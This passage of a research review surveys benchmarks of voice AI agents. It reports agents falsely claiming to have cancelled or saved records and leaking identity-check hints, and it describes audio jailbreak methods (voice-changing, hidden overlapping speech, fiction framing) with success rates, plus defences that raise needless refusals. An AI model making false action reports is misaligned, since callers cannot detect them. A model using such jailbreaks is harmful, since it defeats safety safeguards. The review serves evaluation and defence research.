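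Agents must also decline when a caller can't prove who they are. In VAmoS Bench, Meyer and colleagues tested 11 bank-card agents on the same 100 simulated calls, three times each, for a total of 3,300 calls. The agents handled direct attempts to get round the identity check well, passing all 33 calls in one scenario where the caller tried a branch-manager bypass. But when callers tried to find out which of their details was wrong, the agents passed only 13 of 33 calls. An agent could refuse to touch the account and still help the caller guess the right answer. VAmoS Bench has no typed version, so it doesn't show whether speech made these leaks more likely.

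### Hesitation and changes of mind

People often correct themselves as they speak, and an agent that acts too early will use the wrong detail. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people, some of them non-native English speakers, making requests with natural pauses, fillers and corrections. A "full-duplex" agent can listen and speak at the same time. An agent passed if it called exactly the right tools with the right arguments.

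| System | Passed, all recordings | Passed, self-corrections | Tool called before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 17.9% |
| Cascade | 45% | 18% | not given |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23.2% |

In one recording, the speaker changed the destination of a flight from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its transcription model settling on the first version before the correction arrived. GPT-Realtime got both details right.

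Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections remain difficult for every system. The evidence is weaker for GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live 2.5, which did almost as well on them as overall. The sample is also small, since the self-correction scores all match whole numbers out of 17, with GPT-Realtime passing 10 and the cascade 3. The test had no typed or fluent versions of the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the hesitant speech.

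Searching for the wrong city is a loss of capability. It becomes a false report only if the agent then claims to have searched for the right one, and the pass score doesn't measure what the agent says. A judge model scores response quality separately, using the expected task and a transcript of the reply but not the tool log. In the Rome example, Grok got 0 for its arguments and full marks for its response. A false confirmation would produce this combination, but the scores alone aren't enough to prove that Grok gave one.

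Gemini Live 3.1 stayed silent on 22 of the 100 recordings, but in 86% of those cases it had called at least one tool. A caller who hears nothing may assume that nothing happened and repeat the request.

Ultravox, by contrast, began 88% of its responses with filler such as "Let me check on that", usually before it had called any tool. Such filler promises an action, so it is honest only if the agent follows through. In the Rome example, Ultravox interrupted the speaker to say that it would update their passport number, which was unrelated to what they were saying.

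### Whole calls and their text baselines

The largest published gaps between text and voice come from *τ-Voice*, a benchmark of 278 customer-service tasks. It takes its tasks, tools and rules from an existing text benchmark and adds a simulated caller who speaks. An agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

The version of *Voice Agents* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from three companies completed 31% to 51% in the clean condition, which has one kind of voice, no noise and strict turn-taking. They completed 26% to 38% in the realistic condition, which has varied accents, noise and interruptions.

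Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The top model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, beat the previous best by 29 points. The previous best was therefore 38%, which is the top of the realistic range, so the 67% is probably for the realistic condition too.

The text and voice agents were given identical tasks, which is why Sierra describes the comparison as free of caveats, but they ran on different models. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and no voice agent in the test was a version of GPT-5 that takes in speech. The best clean voice score, 51%, is 34 points below GPT-5's score but only three below the 54% scored by GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length. Neither gap isolates the effect of speech. Sierra attributes the latest jump to adding reasoning to a voice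 model, which suggests that a lack of reasoning caused much of the original gap.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that in runs by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same Grok model completed 52.1% of the tasks and GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8%.

All of these figures measure capability. An agent that fails and admits it gets the same zero as one that fails and claims success.

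### The right tool and the wrong result

A cascade can fail for reasons unrelated to sound. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the text model inside a cascade by giving it the caller's words as a transcript. Another language model played the caller, and a simulated database returned an error if the agent sent the wrong arguments. The benchmark has 490 scenarios in seven languages, in areas such as banking, healthcare and deliveries.

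Six of the seven models tested chose tools about equally well, earning 82% to 89% of the available points. They differed more on argument values (65% to 78%) and most on reaching the result the caller wanted (42% to 73%). Their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points. A test of tool choice alone would have missed most of these differences.

Some of the differences were in what callers would hear. GPT-5.2 said nothing alongside 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, and of the 461 conversations it ended itself, it ended 460 without a word. This silence isn't a lie, but it leaves callers to guess whether their request went through.

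Mishra and colleagues also checked that their scoring separates failure from dishonesty. They edited calls, changing only one thing in each. When the tool failed and the agent admitted it, the judge lowered the score for the outcome but not for truthful reporting. When the agent claimed a success that hadn't happened, the judge marked the report as unsupported. This scoring would distinguish the honest failure from the false confirmation in the invented clinic call.

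The judge also flagged broken rules that the scenario's criteria didn't cover, raising between 162 and 1,051 flags per model. The researchers checked 12 of these flags and found them all justified, including one for an agent that claimed to have saved a record when no tool result supported this. The flags don't affect the score, so a model's headline result can leave out some false reports.

Because the models read text throughout, MTVA-Bench can't measure a modality gap. It also provides little evidence about misheard words, since only 10 scenarios include transcription errors. Another 43 split a caller's sentence into separate messages. The results mainly show that the text model in a cascade can make its own mistakes even when the transcript is perfect.

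### Claiming an action that never happened

VAmoS Bench provides the most direct count of false reports in spoken calls. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed checks and found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 cases, no tool evidence supported the agent's claim. In four, the claim contradicted a tool's result. In the other nine, the agent announced something too early or misdescribed the existing state of an account.

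One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the record showed a single order and no cancellation. A caller cannot detect such an error during the call.

These 27 cases are 2.1% of the failed checks, so most of the failures Meyer and colleagues found were of other kinds. But 27 is a minimum, because only seven of the cases came from checks that directly required a truthful account of the system's state. The other 20 were found because the judge mentioned the mismatch while explaining a different failure. A test that checked every spoken claim against the tool log might find more.

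*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) scored capability and faithfulness separately for 12 voice systems, running each through 213 scenarios five times. Task completion depends on the final state of the database, while faithfulness measures whether the agent kept to its instructions, the tool results and what the user said. An agent can therefore complete a task but still misstate a fee or skip a required confirmation along the way. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest task completion score (0.739) but scored only 0.360 on faithfulness. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 scored lower on task completion (0.609) but much higher on faithfulness (0.754).

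The faithfulness measure also covers broken company rules, so a low score doesn't prove dishonesty. Bogavelli and colleagues also judge a cascade's text model against the transcript it received, but a speech-to-speech model against what the user meant. If both systems mishear a booking code and repeat the wrong code with equal confidence, the error can therefore lower only the speech-to-speech model's score.

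Their third measure, speech fidelity, covers errors that don't appear in a transcript. In a cascade, the text model may write the correct confirmation code but the TTS program may read out a different one. Average scores were high, from 0.913 to 0.996, but most of the errors were in codes made of letters and numbers. Users have nothing to compare these codes with, so they may not notice when the agent gives them false information, even though its text model was right.

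AI agents also make false reports outside voice interfaces. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported problems with AI agents, 679 reports (10.3%) described an agent misrepresenting its actions. One user found that a function had never run, although the agent had said it had. Because these are complaints, they don't show how often agents make false claims, but they do show that a voice agent's false reports could have carried over from text.

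To find out whether speech makes the problem worse, a researcher would have to give the same agent the same tasks in typed and spoken form, then count the claims that the tool log doesn't support. Neither VAmoS Bench nor EVA-Bench includes that comparison.

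## What changes when the words stay the same and the sound changes

When someone says a request aloud instead of typing it, the model also receives cues to the speaker's age, accent and mood, as well as sounds from the room. Researchers isolate the effects of these differences by keeping the transcript fixed and changing one feature of the recording. Their experiments are mostly about refusal, with some evidence on fairness and privacy, but none measures calibration.

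### Two ways to use a fixed transcript

Suppose a caller asks how to drill holes in a wall. An adult should get instructions, while a child should hear that this is a job for an adult. The request is harmless and worded the same way in both cases, so the model can tell the callers apart only by their voices, and a tester looks for a change in the answer. If the request is plainly harmful, the model should refuse whether the caller sounds calm or furious, so the tester hopes to find no change.

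Both recordings are speech, so comparing them doesn't measure the modality gap (T2 against T3). To measure the gap, the tester also needs a typed version that describes any relevant sound in words.

A cascade that passes on only a plain transcript can't adapt to the child, but a speech language model at least has access to the difference in sound.

### A harmless request in a child's voice

Tier 2 of VoxSafeBench applies this design to harmless requests. To make sure each transcript was harmless by itself, Wang and colleagues first had a text model flag any request that a cautious assistant would refuse or hedge on. A human reviewer then checked whether an adult in a quiet room could expect a straight answer. They rewrote or dropped any request that failed either check.

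The researchers then added a risk through the sound alone, such as a child's voice or slurred speech. A judge model sorted the responses into direct answers, answers with a warning, refusals, and unusable or generic replies. The safety awareness rate is the share of responses that warn or refuse and also name the cue, for instance by saying the speaker sounds like a child.

To check that these expectations were reasonable, the researchers wrote the cue into the transcript ("The speaker is a child") and gave it to three text models. They used the safest result for each cue as the reference. The table compares this reference with the audio models' results, in percent. For bystanders, the table shows the equivalent privacy score, and the reference comes from Gemini-3-Pro alone.

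| Cue in the sound | Best audio model, aware | Reference with the cue written, aware | GPT-4o-Audio, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 49.3 (Gemini-3-Flash) | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| Angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool | 20.0 (Gemini-3-Flash) | 88.8 | 91.3 |
| Slurred speech | 76.1 (Gemini-3-Pro) | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| Child audible behind an adult | 49.3 (Qwen3-Omni, thinking) | 99.5 | 97.5 |
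| Extremist or sexual audio that the user wants to broadcast | 50.9 (Gemini-3-Pro) | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Bystanders within earshot of a private matter | 94.3 (Gemini-3-Pro) | 100.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4o-Audio gave every child a direct answer. Gemini-3-Flash did best, averaging 49.3% (35.5% in English and 63.0% in Chinese), but most of the responses it got credit for were warnings followed by an answer. It refused only 7.5% of the children's requests in English and 15.0% in Chinese.

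A low rate of direct answers doesn't make a model safe. Kimi-Audio answered only 17.5% of the angry speakers directly, but it showed awareness of the anger in 1.3% of cases. The rest of its replies were broken, off-topic or generic. The scoring can also be too strict, since it gives no credit for a sensible caution that doesn't mention the speaker's voice.

The written reference may make the gap look larger than it is, because it uses the safest of three models and because stating in writing that the speaker is a child also signals that age matters. Wang and colleagues treat the reference as a check on the test items, not as a ceiling for audio models.

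Synthetic speech probably didn't cause the failures on the cues that the researchers checked with human recordings. That check used adult speakers and did not cover children's voices or slurred speech. The main reassurance for those two cues is that human annotators recognised them in at least 98% of clips.

In another privacy task, which uses human recordings throughout, one person shares a secret and either that person or an impostor later asks for it. Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate model, but it revealed the secret to about 36% of impostors in English and half in Chinese. Most of the open models were correct about half the time, no better than chance.

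### Not hearing, not acting and not knowing

When a model gives a child drilling instructions, it may have failed to detect that the speaker is a child, detected this but not adjusted its answer, or lacked the knowledge that a child should get a different answer. Wang and colleagues used two controls to separate these explanations.

They replaced the request with a direct question about the cue, such as "Is the voice in the audio a child or an adult?", and kept the audio unchanged. A wrong answer suggests that the model missed the cue. They also gave the same model the original request with the cue written out. If it still answered as usual, hearing the cue better wouldn't have helped.

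The table shows both controls for two models, in percent.

| Model and cue | Identified the cue when asked | Aware when the cue was heard | Aware when the cue was written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, child in background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, angry speaker | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
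| Qwen3-Omni (thinking), child speaking | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking), slurred speech | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking), child in background | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking), angry speaker | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro usually recognised a child's voice, and it usually responded well when the child was mentioned in writing. When the only cue was the sound of the voice, it showed awareness in only 39.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this the speech grounding gap, in which a model identifies a cue in the audio when asked and handles it well in writing, but does not act on it when it is only heard.

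The shortfall from the reference can be split into two parts:

reference − heard = (written − heard) + (reference − written)

For Gemini-3-Pro and a child's voice, the gap is 53 points (92.5 − 39.5). Writing the cue out recovers 45.5 of them. The other 7.5 remain even in text, so they reflect missing knowledge or a failure to apply it.

Some of the 45.5 points could come from children's voices that the model missed. But Gemini-3-Pro identified the child in 83.1% of the clips and showed awareness in 39.5%, so in at least 43.6% it could identify the child but didn't adapt its answer. The version of Qwen3-Omni that doesn't reason first identified the child in 90.0% of clips and showed awareness in 0.5%, so its minimum is 89.5%.

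These minimums hold only if the direct question fairly tests what a model hears. The researchers asked it about the same clips, apparently all with a child speaking, so a model inclined to answer "child" would score well whatever it heard. Ruling this out would require adult recordings. Kimi-Audio seems to have been inclined to answer "adult" instead. It identified the child in only 1.3% of clips, far below chance, so it must have called nearly every child an adult.

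When the transcript stated that the speaker was agitated, Gemini-3-Pro's awareness of anger rose only from 16.3% to 32.0%, compared with 88.8% for the reference. Most of its shortfall on this cue therefore comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from the audio.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the grounding gap is the main cause of failure in the strongest models. Their figures support this for Gemini-3-Pro, where writing the cue out recovered most of the shortfall for every cue except anger. The support is weaker for the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, where writing the cue out recovered less than half of the shortfall on six of the seven cues tested. Much of that model's apparent speech problem was therefore already present in text.

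### What a reminder or extra training adds

All the Tier 2 results come from models that had received a general reminder to consider who is speaking, how they are speaking and what is happening in the background, which ordinary users don't give. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni with and without such a reminder. Its average awareness across six safety tasks was 29.0% with the reminder and 14.6% without it. When a child was audible behind an adult speaker, awareness was 45.8% with the reminder and zero without it.

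The same researchers trained the model to respond without a reminder the way it would with one. This raised the average to 40.3%, with little effect on general ability. Awareness of a child speaking rose much less, from 6.1% to 18.4%, even though the training data included children's voices.

A separate experiment with children's voices had far better results. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 70 requests that are fine for adults but risky for children, such as how to repair a broken lamp. Qwen2.5-Omni adapted its answer to a child's voice in 5 of the 70 cases and Kimi-Audio in 3. After training on 9,000 synthetic recordings, in which speakers with different traits said the same words, the models adapted in 68 and 69 cases, respectively.

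On a larger set of requests spoken by both children and adults, about 97% of the trained models' answers suited the speaker, so the models had not simply learned to treat everyone as a child. But the test appears to have used the same 11 synthetic child voices as the training. In a similar test involving the speaker's gender, Kimi-Audio's score fell from 96.5% to 68.5% with new voices, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell only to 92.0%. Some of the success with children may therefore depend on the models having been trained on the same voices.

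### When the voice should make no difference

How people sound can affect a model's answers. In Tier 2's fairness tasks, two speakers read the same first-person script, and the model has to choose, for example, which would make the better chief architect. Because the candidates differ only in how they sound, a fair model again prefers neither.

Gemini-3-Pro gave fair answers to spoken English questions about competence 53.2% of the time when the words stated the difference between candidates (Tier 1), but 4.0% of the time when only the voices or background sounds differed (Tier 2). In both tiers, the wording of the questions pushed models to choose a candidate. Adding an explicit neutral option raised the average share of fair answers in Tier 2 from 2.8% to 14.3%, but the gap between the tiers barely changed.

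A model that picks a candidate at random is unfair without being prejudiced. To detect a consistent preference, the researchers asked each question twice with the speakers in opposite orders and calculated a net bias score:

net bias = (stereotyped choices − counter-stereotyped choices) ÷ all judged answers

When the question was in English, Gemini-3-Pro tended to favour the calm speaker over the emotional one, with a net bias of +35.8%. When the question about the same audio was in Chinese, it tended to favour the emotional speaker instead (−41.4%). The model evidently used the speaker's tone to choose between equal candidates, although it often failed to give safer advice when it heard a child's voice.

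Whether a model refuses a harmful request should not depend on the speaker's mood either. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* tested this with 520 harmful instructions, which a TTS program read in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities. Emotional clips stayed in the set only if at least three listeners agreed on both the emotion and its strength. The paper also tested the typed instructions.

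The study uses two measures. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a judge model considered both compliant and harmful. The table gives results for four of the ten models as percentages, and the last column shows the range across the five emotions.

| Model and measure | Typed | Neutral voice | Emotional voices |
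|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, no refusal | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.95–5.51 |
| Qwen2-Audio, unsafe | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.15–2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, no refusal | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.13–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, unsafe | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.13–0.38 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, no refusal | 1.15 | 5.19 | 4.62–23.72 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, unsafe | 1.15 | 3.27 | 3.14–8.01 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, no refusal | 1.92 | 8.46 | 7.82–13.01 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, unsafe | 1.35 | 3.08 | 2.76–4.81 |

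Qwen2-Audio answered 5 of the 520 typed instructions without a refusal phrase, and 36 when they were spoken in a neutral voice, but the number of unsafe answers fell from 12 to 8. Most of the answers to spoken instructions that lacked a refusal phrase were therefore not harmful, so the rise in non-refusals is not clear evidence that safeguards weaken in speech. Counting refusal phrases also misses some harmful answers, since at least 7 of the 12 unsafe answers to typed instructions contained one. The written prompt that accompanied the spoken instructions may have contributed to the rise in non-refusals.

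Emotion changed the rates further, but not always for the worse. Qwen2-Audio refused more often with every emotion than with a neutral voice. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused less often with an angry voice than with a neutral one, failing to refuse 23.7% of the time. Its rate of unsafe answers was 16.9% for strong anger, compared with about 3.5% for mild and moderate anger.

The researchers conclude that moderate emotion is often the most dangerous. It produced the highest unsafe rate in five of the ten models, but they tested intensity only for the emotion with the highest unsafe rate in each model. Eight of the models are open, two are early versions of Gemini, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Later models refuse harmful requests much more often, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

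Accents also affect models unevenly. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests with different accents, genders and TTS programs, and with human speakers. The average rate of harmful answers stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. But a British accent cut SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%.

### Deliberate attacks through audio

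An attacker can choose the sound to get around a model's refusals. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, divide audio jailbreaks into four classes. Semantic attacks change the wording, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Acoustic attacks change how the speaker sounds. Signal attacks process the recording, and embedding attacks target the model's numerical representation of the sound.

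Benchmarks usually report the attack success rate, but studies set different thresholds for success. Peng and colleagues, for instance, have a judge model rate each answer from 1 to 5 and count a 4 or 5 as a success.

Some attacks try many versions of a request and count as successful if any version works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time. On ten open models, Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 7.1% for plain spoken requests and 45.8% for an attack that repeatedly changed the speaker's voice. A persistent attacker could achieve the higher rate, but a single request in an unusual voice isn't necessarily six times as likely to succeed as a plain one.

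Plain harmful requests succeed only slightly more often in speech than in text, averaging 21.5% and 17.0% across the 12 models Peng and colleagues tested. But the gap varied by model. For LLaMA-Omni, the success rate rose from 9.6% for typed requests to 58.9% for spoken ones, while for Qwen2-Audio it rose only from 6.9% to 7.3%. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that written jailbreaks can carry over to speech more easily when a model represents speech and text more similarly, and safeguards may carry over in the same way.

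Overlapping speech has no direct equivalent in text. In one VoxSafeBench task, a harmless request in the foreground covers a harmful one spoken underneath. Models gave unsafe answers to between 4.7% and 15.2% of these clips, depending on the model and language. To find out whether the overlap was responsible, Wang and colleagues also asked each hidden request alone:

overlap-induced conversion = unsafe answers to requests handled safely when asked alone ÷ all unsafe answers to overlapping speech

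The conversion rate ranged from 46.8% to 81.6%, so for most models, more than half of the unsafe answers were to requests that the model handled safely when they were asked alone. Each rate is based on only 27 to 77 unsafe answers. It also leaves out any harmful requests that a model answered when they were asked alone but missed or ignored when they were hidden under other speech. Without a count of those, we can't tell from the conversion rate whether overlap makes a model less safe overall.

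### What defences cost

The simplest defence is a written instruction telling the model to reject harmful requests. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. A separate program that screened the audio before it reached the model raised these refusals only to 30.7%, but attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time on average. It barely affected the attack that kept changing the speaker's voice, which succeeded 44.1% of the time.

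Defences can also check the model's answer, or steer its internal activity while it writes one. Peng and colleagues compared three protective instructions with two filters on the finished answer. The best instruction lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 34.1%, but reduced accuracy on spoken quiz questions by 6.3%. The best filter lowered the success rate to 35.7%, with little effect on accuracy. However, a safety filter is unlikely to block an ordinary quiz answer, so this test could miss the needless refusals that Feng and colleagues found.

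## How listeners judge the confidence of a spoken answer

How an assistant sounds also matters, because even a well-calibrated model protects callers only if they notice the uncertainty in its answers. Listener experiments test whether people notice it, so they are relevant to calibration but not to refusal.

### Words and delivery

A spoken answer conveys confidence through its words and its delivery. Hedges such as "I think" and "possibly" weaken a claim by varying amounts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people express doubt and reports that "possible" can mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%.

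In human speech, delivery (mainly pace, pitch and pauses) tends to reflect how sure the speaker is. *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* reports that when witnesses were completely sure of a statement, they spoke faster and louder, with shorter pauses.

Synthetic speech has no such built-in link, and a cascade's TTS program normally receives no information about how likely the reply is to be wrong. A caller who hears "I think the last train leaves at 11:40" will probably check the timetable if the voice slows down, says "um" before the time and rises at the end. If the voice is brisk and falls at the end, the caller may take "I think" as a figure of speech.

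Transcript scores miss this difference because they measure only the wording. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how confident written answers sounded and trained a small program to predict them. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but it would give both readings about the train the same score. The transcript scoring that OpenAI used for most of the voice tests in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) would do the same.

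### Intonation, pace and hesitation

The most careful evidence on human speech comes from *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recorded made-up words and used software to vary their pitch, loudness and duration at random. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs and chose which version of each word sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they chose which sounded more dishonest.

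Words sounded more certain when they were spoken faster, began louder and fell in pitch towards the end. Pace had a moderate to large effect (0.67 in standard-deviation units), while average pitch had no reliable effect.

The same features made a voice sound honest. Listeners' choices in the two sessions matched 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is fairly close to the most one could expect, since listeners who judged the same pair twice for certainty made the same choice only 70% of the time. A confident delivery could therefore make an answer seem honest as well as certain. However, when Goupil and colleagues told new listeners that the speakers might be bluffing at poker, the listeners disagreed about which voices sounded dishonest.

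Similar cues affect how confident synthetic speech sounds. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues used a text-to-speech program trained on one man's spontaneous speech to produce eight sentences, each in 27 versions. The versions differed in pitch, pace and whether an "uh" came at the start, in the middle or not at all. Thirty-four listeners rated each clip on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

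Every sentence began with "I think", so differences between versions of a sentence came from the delivery. The most confident versions were fast and low-pitched with no "uh", while the most hesitant were slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle. The "uh" mattered most, with an F statistic of 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for pace. The F statistic compares the variation a feature produces with the leftover variation.

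The two studies seem to disagree about average pitch. To explain this, Kirkland and colleagues suggest that their program may have raised the average pitch of some clips by adding a rise at the end, the cue that mattered in the French experiment.

*Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes a pilot in which 28 students rated synthetic answers. The more cues of doubt an answer contained, the more uncertain it sounded. Intonation and hesitation had clearer effects than pauses.

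These experiments asked people how a voice sounded. They didn't ask whether anyone would act differently on what it said.

### Whether spoken doubt changes decisions

A hedge is useful if it makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many of those answers a listener might accept.

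| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 70% |
| Hedges on every answer | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 70% |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 87% |

Hedging every answer makes the listener more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work with a similar result for written advice, in which hedges lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer AI answers but did not improve accuracy.

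*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) uses a text experiment that can separate these cases. Participants see 50 questions with answers from an assistant called Marvin, half of them wrong, and decide whether to rely on each answer. In one condition, Marvin hedges its wrong answers and states its right ones confidently. A spoken version would show whether callers can use spoken hedges, especially if the researchers also varied the voice.

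The nearest spoken experiment, in *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), uses weather forecasts. Participants ran an imaginary road company and decided, for each of 12 evenings, whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a frozen, unsalted road cost $3,000, so the best choice was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least a third.

In the second of two experiments, 128 people heard the forecast in one of five versions:

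- plain words in an ordinary synthetic voice
- plain words in a hesitant voice
- hedged words in an ordinary voice
- hedged words in a hesitant voice
- hedged words in a hesitant voice that also rose as if asking a question

The hesitant voice paused before numbers, and it said numbers and hedges at about two thirds of normal speed and at a slightly lower pitch. The third version has the conflict described earlier, in which the words express doubt but the voice doesn't.

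The five versions made no detectable difference to people's decisions, their confidence in those decisions or their trust in the forecast. People could apparently still hear the doubt, because in pilot studies they ranked the questioning rise in pitch as the clearest sign of vagueness in the voice.

This is weak evidence that spoken doubt has no effect. Only about 26 people heard each version, and all the forecasts already gave a range of temperatures, so the hedges added little information. The lowered pitch may also have offset the effect of the hesitation, since lower voices sounded more confident in the Kirkland experiment.

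Among 132 people who read the forecasts, those who got the plainest wording trusted it most, and those who got the heaviest hedging, in italics, trusted it least. Hedges may therefore lose some of their force when people hear them, though an effect found in readers but not in listeners could also be due to chance.

### The same forecast heard and read

The first experiment by Stokes and colleagues compared spoken forecasts with text and charts, with 109 participants. People who heard the forecast trusted it 9% to 17% more than people who read it, where trust was the average of ratings for usefulness, clarity and accuracy. Listeners also left dangerous roads unsalted more often than people who saw a chart. In the second experiment, participants again trusted speech more than charts, but the difference in risky decisions disappeared.

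*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, used six synthetic voices and 218 participants. In the speech and text conditions, participants saw a chart with its temperature scale removed and either heard or read a forecast in the same words. A separate group saw a normal chart and no forecast in words. This time trust was about the same, at 6.7 out of 10 for speech and 6.3 for text, a difference that could be due to chance.

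The follow-up did find that listeners were slightly more sure of their own decisions than readers were. On a scale from 50% to 100%, listeners averaged 85.5 and readers 82.4, even though readers made the best choice somewhat more often.

Memory may explain part of this, because readers can look back at a number, while most listeners played the forecast only once. If so, the worse decisions come from speech as a medium, and a more hesitant voice would not help much.

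The experiments give mixed support to the idea that people trust the same words more when they hear them. They also used weather forecasts that were not presented as an assistant's answers. Someone who asks an assistant a question can judge the answer by other evidence, such as how often the assistant has been wrong before.

### A current human-like voice

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested newer synthetic speech in a task closer to everyday use. Eighty-one people, most under 35, read short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard advice from what they took to be an AI symptom checker and chose again. The researchers had scripted the advice to agree with each person half the time and contradict them the other half.

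A lively ElevenLabs voice, with audible breaths and the German filler "ähm", delivered half of the advice, and a flat Microsoft voice delivered the rest. Participants rated the lively voice as warmer, more human-like and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

People changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases when the advice contradicted them and 1% when it agreed. The voice had no significant effect on how often they changed it, either on its own or in interaction with the advice. On a seven-point scale, agreement raised people's confidence by about one point more than contradiction did. This effect differed between the voices by only 0.05 points, and a difference larger than about a third of a point is unlikely given the data.

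The estimate for people's choices is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The lively voice also differed from the flat one in several ways. Its warmth may have encouraged people to follow the advice while its hesitations discouraged them, which would leave no overall difference. To test whether delivery signals confidence, a study would need one voice to read the same advice twice, once sounding sure and once sounding doubtful.

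The experiment shows that rating a voice as trustworthy is different from following its advice. It can't show whether people trusted the advice too much, because the researchers did not treat any diagnosis as the correct one.

### OpenAI's persuasion study

In 2024, OpenAI tested how much GPT-4o's voice could change people's political opinions. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, with the AI or with a human, and the researchers measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences.

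GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as human conversations did. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips). OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium risk. But the text study used different materials and a different measure of opinion, so the ratings can't be used to conclude that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text.

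The study used a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI has since replaced, so its results are weak evidence of how persuasive current voices are. It also doesn't measure misplaced trust, which is relying on an answer more than its accuracy justifies, because a party preference has no correct answer. A model can persuade people of something true without harming calibration, and a caller who had no opinion about a train time can act on a wrong one without being persuaded of anything.

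OpenAI treated these as separate risks. Elsewhere in the same document, it warned that a human-like voice could make people's trust in false statements "increasingly miscalibrated" and said it planned to study emotional reliance on the model further.

### Should a machine hesitate?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models lack many of the ways people signal doubt and should imitate some of them. People normally protect themselves from bad information by judging the source and the plausibility of the claim. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can do neither very well, so signs of uncertainty matter more, but they are often missing. In a 2025 test that the paper cites, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

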